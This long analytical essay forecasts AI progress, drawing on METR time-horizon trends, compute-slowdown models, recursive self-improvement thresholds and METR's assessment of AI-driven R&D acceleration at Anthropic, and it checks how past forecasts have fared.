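*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute a company uses for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and β (not the β in METR's formula) measures how much harder it gets to find ideas as the easy ones run out.

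If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the same rate. When training and experimental compute also grow together, the result is

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here ε, estimated at about 0.45, is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in training compute. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

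To check whether ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. A single value of ε fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. However, the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

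In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. With these projections, the 50% horizon in the model reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, and there are hints of this in the largest models, even a one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by seven years instead of two.

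The dates need updating because the horizon has grown faster than the study's trend. The table below starts from the May 2026 horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%, and uses METR's slower doubling time of 196 days. For illustration, it assumes that growth in the horizon halves at the start of 2028.

| Milestone | Steady growth | Growth halves in January 2028 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
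| One month of work at 50% | March 2028 | May 2028 | 2 months |
| One month of work at 80% | April 2029 | July 2030 | 15 months |
| One year of work at 50% | February 2030 | March 2032 | 25 months |

A compute slowdown in 2028 would therefore hardly affect the one-month milestone at 50% success. At the faster doubling time of 131 days, AI would reach it in 2027. The slowdown would affect projections for year-long tasks much more.

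The size of the delay depends on what is assumed to drive algorithmic progress. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress depends only on compute, the horizon's growth rate also halves. When Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on human researchers too, the growth rate falls by about 45%. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, it would fall by 27%, because only the 54% of growth that comes directly from compute would be affected.

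It's hard to settle this with past data, which also can't show whether AI follows Moore's law or Wright's. The Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales supports the study's assumption. However, Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, in which case gains from scale would inflate their estimates only slightly. The study also assumes that AI researchers couldn't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

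### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models whose pretraining was no better. Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text more accurately. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's report.

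| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but scored lower than both o1 and o3.

Gains of this kind are likely to slow. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute, and the total grows 4.5-fold a year. At first, the company can increase reinforcement learning 20-fold a year at little extra cost. But reinforcement learning's share of the total would rise to 4% after one year, 20% after two and 88% after three. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the total.

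METR wrote in its original paper that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, but thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate above the 2019–2024 trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and October 2024 on METR's time horizon, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that Anthropic's recent speed-up may be the same gain OpenAI made earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this account, each company has sped up once, rather than the industry speeding up twice. This weakens the case for superexponential growth, but it doesn't show that the gain is about to fade. In nostalgebraist's reading of the data, progress at each company has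 been roughly steady since its speed-up, which is about two years in OpenAI's case.

Pretraining has also begun to improve again. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI credits the improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The loss curve calls for some caution because OpenAI measured it on a small set of text. If the curve is right, pretraining picked up before the gains from reinforcement learning ran out, as in Ge and colleagues' model of several S-curves. A forecaster who expected progress to slow in 2026 because reinforcement learning was using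 up its share of compute would have missed the improvement in pretraining.

### Long tasks and work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning requires practice tasks, and models learn more slowly from long ones. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, an attempt at a one-hour task takes six minutes, while an attempt at a month-long task takes about 17 hours. A company could therefore grade 167 attempts at the short task in the time it takes to grade one at the long task. When a long attempt fails, it is also harder to tell which of its many steps went wrong.

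Long tasks are expensive to create too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Organizations that test models are also short of long tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes METR's work on building longer ones.

A model may not need to practise on month-long tasks if skills such as catching its own mistakes carry over from shorter ones. Existing software also provides many long tasks that a computer can mark, as METR showed with MirrorCode, although a model can't learn from them how to decide what to build.

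That kind of work lacks a cheap and reliable score, partly because people may disagree about whether the result was good, as Lee points out. Companies can pay experts to judge the work, but if each judgment takes an hour at $150, judging a million attempts would cost $150 million. AI could do the judging for much less, but in METR's November tests the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and a model trained on a poor judge's scores may learn the judge's mistakes.

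A shortage of good judgments might not show up in the benchmark trend, because the time horizon could keep doubling on tasks that a computer can mark while progress on other work slowed. Naam sees this in OpenAI's internal records, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and the same records imply that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October. Both figures could also change if staff began giving agents different work.

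### What a long attempt costs

A company pays for training once, but using more computation per attempt adds to the cost of every use. The cost of an agent can also rise faster than the length of its task, because the model processes everything it has done so far at each step, making later steps more expensive. If nothing reduced this cost, a model doing a task with ten times as many steps would have to process about 100 times as much text.

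The table below compares two cases with the cost of hiring a person at $150 an hour. The computing cost of $100 for a 16-hour task is an assumption for illustration.

| Task length | Person | Agent, if cost grows in proportion to length | Agent, if cost grows with the square of length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $100 | $100 |
| One month | $25,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One year | $300,000 | $12,500 | $1.6 million |

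In practice, companies store earlier computation for reuse, and agents replace old material with short summaries, so the true cost is probably much closer to the third column than the last. Failures raise the cost, because an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, even when the attempts are independent, and a person still has to check the results.

Running a model at a given level of capability also gets cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. If agents' costs fell that fast for a fixed task length and rose in proportion to length, the cost of a task as long as the horizon at the time would rise about 10% a year at METR's slower growth rate and roughly double each year at its faster one. For several years, neither increase would stop companies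 from using agents on valuable work, because human labor is expensive. If costs grew with the square of task length, they would rise fourfold a year even at the slower rate. AI might then be able to complete year-long projects but be too expensive for most customers to use on them.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies or governments could also decide to slow progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined possible legislation and again rejected a general pause.

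The outline would limit how quickly AI can help build better AI. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the limit to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

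The wait would have little effect on ordinary progress, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the next model by only 20 to 30 days. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 54 to 81 days. A company could produce at most four to six such generations a year, however fast research became. The rule would therefore mainly limit the sudden acceleration that some people expect from AI-run research.

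No government has adopted the proposal, but Gupta notes that US lawmakers are preparing to debate AI rules again when the new Congress convenes in January. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. By the same calculation, with research 1.5 times as fast, the wait would delay its next model by about five days. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If the time horizon of Anthropic's models would otherwise double every 131 to 196 days, a six-week delay lowers the horizon on a given date by 14% to 20%, but it doesn't change the growth rate afterwards.

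Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests a different rule in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would agree on common limits, set partly in terms of pretraining loss, and would not cross them until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Other critics want much more than a delay, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

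Competition with China limits how far US companies are likely to slow down. Amodei accepts that if they slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

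## Whether AI's help with AI research will keep growth going

Limits on compute would matter less if AI did more of the research that improves AI. Much of this research is programming, such as writing training code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. A model that programs better speeds up work on its successor, which then speeds up work on the model after that. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, although some sources, including The Indian Express, use the term only for an AI that designs its successor without human help.

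AI's help with AI research can raise the pace of progress just once, or it can make each improvement arrive sooner than the last. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR describes it in its *Notes* as an introduction to a new paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Tadepalli proposed an explicit threshold for this in October.

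### When each improvement speeds up the next

Tadepalli starts from a standard equation for the growth of a technology:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is the amount of research per year and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, *A* keeps rising but its percentage growth slows.

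Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each chip's research output grows as *A*^η. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λη−β), so it rises as the technology improves if

*r* = λη/β > 1

Tadepalli calls *r* the efficiency returns. It is the number of times the AI workforce doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. The workforce grows because better software gets more research out of the same chips.

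If *r* is 2, the workforce quadruples when total research doubles. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but a workforce four times as large does it in half the time. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.41-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. The table assumes no duplication and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| Efficiency returns | First doubling of total research | Second | Third | Fourth | AI workforce after the fourth |
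| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4 times as large |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.4 months | 10.9 months | 10.4 months | 19 times as large |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 256 times as large |

With returns of 2, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. With returns of 0.5, research never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Tadepalli's best estimate, used in the middle row, is above the threshold, but the equation would take 21 years to reach infinity, and for the first few years the growth would be hard to tell from an ordinary exponential. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't by itself mean progress will be sudden.

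### Why a larger AI workforce is not enough

This calculation assumes that AI can do every research task. Earlier growth models often made a similar assumption by adding all researchers together as units of labour. Tadepalli points out that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

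Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People do the rest, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even an unlimited AI workforce can raise research output by at most a factor of

(1/(1−α))^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is zero, this is the ceiling from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which gives the following multiples of what the human researchers could do alone.

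| Size of AI workforce | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the human workforce | 4.3 times the research | 11 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 68 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | 366 times |

If AI can do only half the tasks, expanding the AI workforce from 10 to 100 times the size of the human workforce adds little. If the AI workforce stays at 10 times, teaching AI the other tasks also stops helping, because the same chips have to do more work. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if both efficiency and capability improve quickly. The condition for capability is λμ > (1−σ)β, where μ is how fast the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as the technology improves.

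Tadepalli estimated capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long research tasks take people. The estimated returns were 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both have to exceed 1, which they did in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random.

That 49% mostly reflects the wide disagreement about how fast software efficiency grows. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth crossed the threshold, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

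The capability estimate may be less reliable than its high value suggests, because it relies on a time horizon measured mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. It also assumes that the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, perhaps choosing what to study, research could still grow about 2,200-fold before hitting the ceiling with a σ of 0.61. It could grow only 54-fold with a σ of 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production.

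Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Suppose, for example, that research output is labour^θ × experiments^(1−θ), and the compute for experiments is fixed. The efficiency condition then becomes θ*r* > 1. If labour and experiments have equal weight, *r* must exceed 2. With an *r* of 1.07, the loop falls below the threshold if experiments have a weight of about 7% or more. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown is the extreme case, which puts all the weight on experiments.

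This probably overstates how much limited compute will slow research, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need, and companies are still buying chips. AI research could therefore speed up for several years, even if it couldn't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of compute.

### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how the loop is working comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, records of code and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews, according to the long extracts Zvi quotes.

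METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier Anthropic estimate, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and that METR attributes the difference to the newer models. The unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see it that way.

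After considering the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its researchers attribute roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though they are very uncertain about that share and think other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level.

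METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose 46% of earlier growth came from better algorithms, the share Tadepalli uses, and the rest came from compute, which has kept growing at its old rate. For total growth to reach 1.9 times its earlier rate, the contribution from algorithms must have roughly tripled, from 0.46 to 1.36 times the earlier total rate. Tadepalli's range of 31% to 71% for the earlier share gives a 2.3-fold to 3.9-fold increase.

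METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experimental compute. It found no sign of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to speed because, as the table above shows, when an AI workforce is large, the tasks it can't do hold back progress the most.

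### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about them.

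The judgment has some indirect support. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing private data have probably seen something persuasive, though they may have misread it.

The AECI could exaggerate the change. It covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warns progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period was 25% higher than Anthropic's, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. Unusually slow early growth would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic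 was catching up on a gain that OpenAI had already made.

METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR separately reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

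Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

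That worry is reasonable for the details of training methods, but it is less clear why it should cover every number that would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risks from more capable models. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

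METR's *Novedades* estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen several times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, which supports the view that progress has sped up not only at Anthropic. But a loss curve can't show how much of the speedup came from AI's help.

### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

The 12-fold figure for productivity at Anthropic is an average of staff's self-ratings, collected largely through informal polls on Slack. METR considers such answers very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into them, and an individual's gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company.

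METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in May in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

It also isn't obvious what respondents mean by such a multiplier. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one strict definition. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely at the time. Few people answering a quick poll are likely to have this comparison in mind.

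A high productivity multiplier does not necessarily mean a strong feedback loop. Using the 46% share again, AI's part of the acceleration implies that it made algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast. If researchers really became 12 times as productive, progress rose only as their productivity to the power of 0.38, which would mean severe diminishing returns or a shortage of something else, such as experimental compute. If they became 2.5 times as productive, Kwa's central estimate for the spring, progress rose almost in proportion to their productivity.

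For a given acceleration in the models, a smaller gain in researchers' productivity is stronger evidence that the loop will sustain itself. The comparison is rough because Kwa's figure is a few months older and counts only help with coding. It would be much more useful if Anthropic measured staff productivity by experiment.

Even knowing that the acceleration is exactly 2 would not show whether the loop is above Tadepalli's threshold. If Anthropic keeps its new pace, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate in the next three years. If its pace instead rises to two, four and then eight times the old rate over those three years, it will make 14 years' worth. METR's estimate fits the start of either path. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models, which fits a pace that is still rising, but the increase is small compared with the uncertainty interval.

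### What has sped up in public

If AI can speed up research in general, public records of discoveries should eventually show it. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used AI agents to collect and analyse such records for software security, mathematics and optimisation, looking for a change in slope around the start of the year. METR warns that some mistakes probably remain in the agents' work.

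Reports of security flaws rose sharply. The last column below scales each partial count for 2026 to a full year.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
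| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI's role is clearest in OpenSSL, where METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws showed signs of AI involvement, though many finders may not have disclosed that they used AI. The increase was generally smaller for serious flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used also grew much more slowly, but attacks can come months or years after a flaw is discovered.

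The evidence in mathematics was harder to interpret. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main public archive of papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers doesn't measure their value. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was on a 1998 list of problems for the next century. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration because such solutions are rare.

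METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of progress in optimisation, the area closest to making AI more efficient. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has improved by about 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013, and only one small speed patch can be credited to AI. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, improved by between 0.6% and 13.1% with each yearly release from 2022 to 2025. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier contributors had made gains of that size without AI.

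The NanoGPT speedrun measures how quickly people can train a language model to match GPT-2 on fixed hardware. That time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, halving roughly every nine months. METR counted five contributions credited to AI, which together account for a fairly small share of the total speedup. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been regular since September. Contributors may have used AI without reporting it, so its effect could be larger.

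This seems to conflict with a near-tripling of algorithmic progress inside Anthropic. One explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws with AI, while volunteers with much smaller budgets run most of the optimisation contests. Another is that companies have good reason not to publish methods that make their own training cheaper. The gains in published examples range from small to moderate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI says work by its GPT-5.6 Sol model made generating text more than 15% more efficient.

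Public researchers may also be working with weaker tools. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, so outsiders had less access to the ability that matters most for the feedback loop. These explanations are plausible, but they make it hard for outsiders to test the claim of acceleration inside companies. The flat public record is a good reason to give some weight to the lower end of METR's range.

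### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Manish Shetty suggest how both records could be right. They compare research to picking apples from a tree, where the higher apples are harder discoveries. People pick slowly but can climb, while an AI agent quickly picks everything within its reach and then makes no further progress, however long it runs.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples at each of ten heights, and people pick 50 a year. A model that can reach the third height picks about 300 apples in a few weeks. Ten times as many copies would finish sooner but pick the same 300. If developers then extend the model's reach by one height a year, AI adds about 100 apples a year, and the total is three times the old pace. If the model's reach stops growing, the total falls back to 50 a year.

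In this example AI triples the pace of discovery, but the pace doesn't keep rising. For that to happen, the extra discoveries would have to help developers extend the model's reach faster each time. An acceleration like Anthropic's could therefore come from apple-picking or from a self-sustaining loop. Security flaws are like the apples too, because they had been in old code for years before a model was capable of finding them. The rate of new reports could fall once AI has searched that code, unless new code adds flaws as quickly as AI finds them.

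In several experiments, agents made quick gains that then ran out. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements when tuning the model by hand, but did not consider them groundbreaking research.

Human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun show a similar difference in depth. Muon, a training method people developed in 2024, cut the training time by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Two of the early AI contributions saved about 1% each by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by merging two operations on the graphics chip. Such changes are useful, but a program has a limited number of them.

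This affects how to read METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. An agent should have a much higher horizon on code that only people have optimised than on code that similar agents have already optimised. METR measured its highest horizon, $3,300, starting from a NanoGPT record that already included AI contributions. The same model might have had a higher horizon on a neglected program, so the result depends on how optimised the code already is as well as on the agent's ability.

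The argument has weak points. Tadepalli objects that it treats AI labour as abundant, whereas agents need chips, and the number of chips limits how fast they can make discoveries. People and agents also work together. A human discovery can let agents make discoveries they couldn't make before, and agents that handle routine work give people more time for harder problems. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though it could not publish the supporting evidence.

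Recent results in mathematics are the strongest challenge to the idea that AI makes only easy discoveries. In early 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described AI as clearing the easiest problems from a long list by Paul Erdős, with about fifty solved and six hundred left. The Jacobian conjecture was hard by any human standard. AI can evidently move on to much harder problems within a year, at least where a proof gives a clear test of success. AI research has fewer such tests, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

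Anthropic could help distinguish apple-picking from a self-sustaining loop by recording how much progress its researchers make between model releases. If apple-picking is right, each new model should bring a burst of improvements that fades within weeks, even if the company runs more copies. In a self-sustaining loop, progress should stay fast between releases and speed up with each new model, even if compute grows no faster. Frequent releases would make the two patterns hard to tell apart, so the company would need to keep some research teams on an older model for several months and compare their progress with that of teams using the new one.

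## How past projections have turned out

Nobody has run that comparison between research teams, so forecasters have had to judge for themselves how long and how fast AI would keep improving. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts from 2025 and early 2026, and they have both overestimated progress and underestimated it.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it projected that the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). A horizon that started at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and doubled every seven months would reach 167 hours in mid-2029.

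On the same trend line, AI would have reached a 16-hour horizon in mid-2027. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached that more than a year early. The new task suite explains perhaps four months of that lead, since it raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. METR's own forecast can't be checked yet. Malo and colleagues now expect a one-month horizon in September 2027 if the trend since 2023 continues, and in November 2028 if the trend since 2019 does. Only the later date falls within METR's original range.

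Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar extrapolation in late 2025. He wrote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the trend implied horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Malo and colleagues report that, in METR's data, an April 2026 model already had horizons of 17.4 and 3.1 hours, though Naam read the second figure off METR's chart as about four hours. So a model reached the trend's year-end values about eight months early.

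On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she allowed for some acceleration. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

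Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) gives her reasons. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She suspected that month-long projects are often bundles of shorter tasks, which a team of agents could divide up.

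It isn't clear that the revision was an improvement. If the horizon was 16 hours in May, it will be about 36 hours at the end of December at METR's long-run rate, 54 at the rate since 2023, and close to 100 only at the rate since 2024, which is the least certain of the three. The 36-hour figure is within Cotra's original range. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so it may never be clear whether either of her forecasts was right.

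Other observers predicted in early 2026 that the doubling time would instead return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would soon take up too much of companies' compute to keep growing so quickly. There was no sign of this by April. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about every three months. Anthropic's models improved faster during 2026, though METR's series ends with Mythos Preview and the forecast has another year to run.

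### What a back-test can prove

Malo and colleagues fitted the exponential trend to the leading models of 2023 and 2024, then used it to predict the 50% horizons of eight leading models released later. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one. A factor of 3.6 is 8 to 12 months of progress at METR's two main doubling times.

The outcomes of these eight forecasts are closely related, so the chance of all eight being too low is higher than the 1 in 256 expected if they were independent and each had an even chance of being too low. Each model builds on earlier ones, often from the same company, and a model counts as leading only if it beats its predecessors. If growth sped up once, in early 2025, and then stayed at the new rate, every later model would lie above the old trend line, and testing twenty more would only confirm the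 same change.

The back-test is therefore closer to one observation than to eight. It shows that capability grew faster over the following 16 months than the 2023 and 2024 trend predicted, but not that trend lines always underestimate AI. A forecaster who multiplied the next prediction by 3.6 would be assuming another speed-up of the same size.

An error this large is also normal for the method. With a *K* of 1, Farmer and Lafond's formula gave a typical error of a factor of 2.9 for a one-year forecast of the time horizon and a factor of five for a two-year forecast. Malo and colleagues' interval for when the horizon will reach one month runs only from April 2027 to February 2028, because it covers variation among the models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks. It also can't account for another change in the trend.

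Outcomes fall outside a well-calibrated 20th-to-80th percentile range 40% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against Cotra's judgment. The misses by Cotra, Greenblatt and METR are also not three independent pieces of evidence, because the same acceleration affected them all.

### Forecasts about code and productivity

According to Redwood Research, Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and that by about March 2026 it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". When Greenblatt checked the 90% forecast in late 2025, he thought it had failed, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

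Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged code to Claude in May 2026, and its stock-market filing reports over 90% of code contributions for September. By that measure, the forecast came true about a year late at Amodei's own company, where staff use AI more heavily than most programmers do. If he meant all code everywhere, no good figure exists to check the forecast against.

The forecast was also about the share of code written by AI, which is a poor measure of productivity. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains of only 20% to 40% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, when AI was probably already writing most of the company's committed code. Someone who took "90% of code" to mean a tenfold gain in output would have been badly wrong even if Amodei's date had been right.

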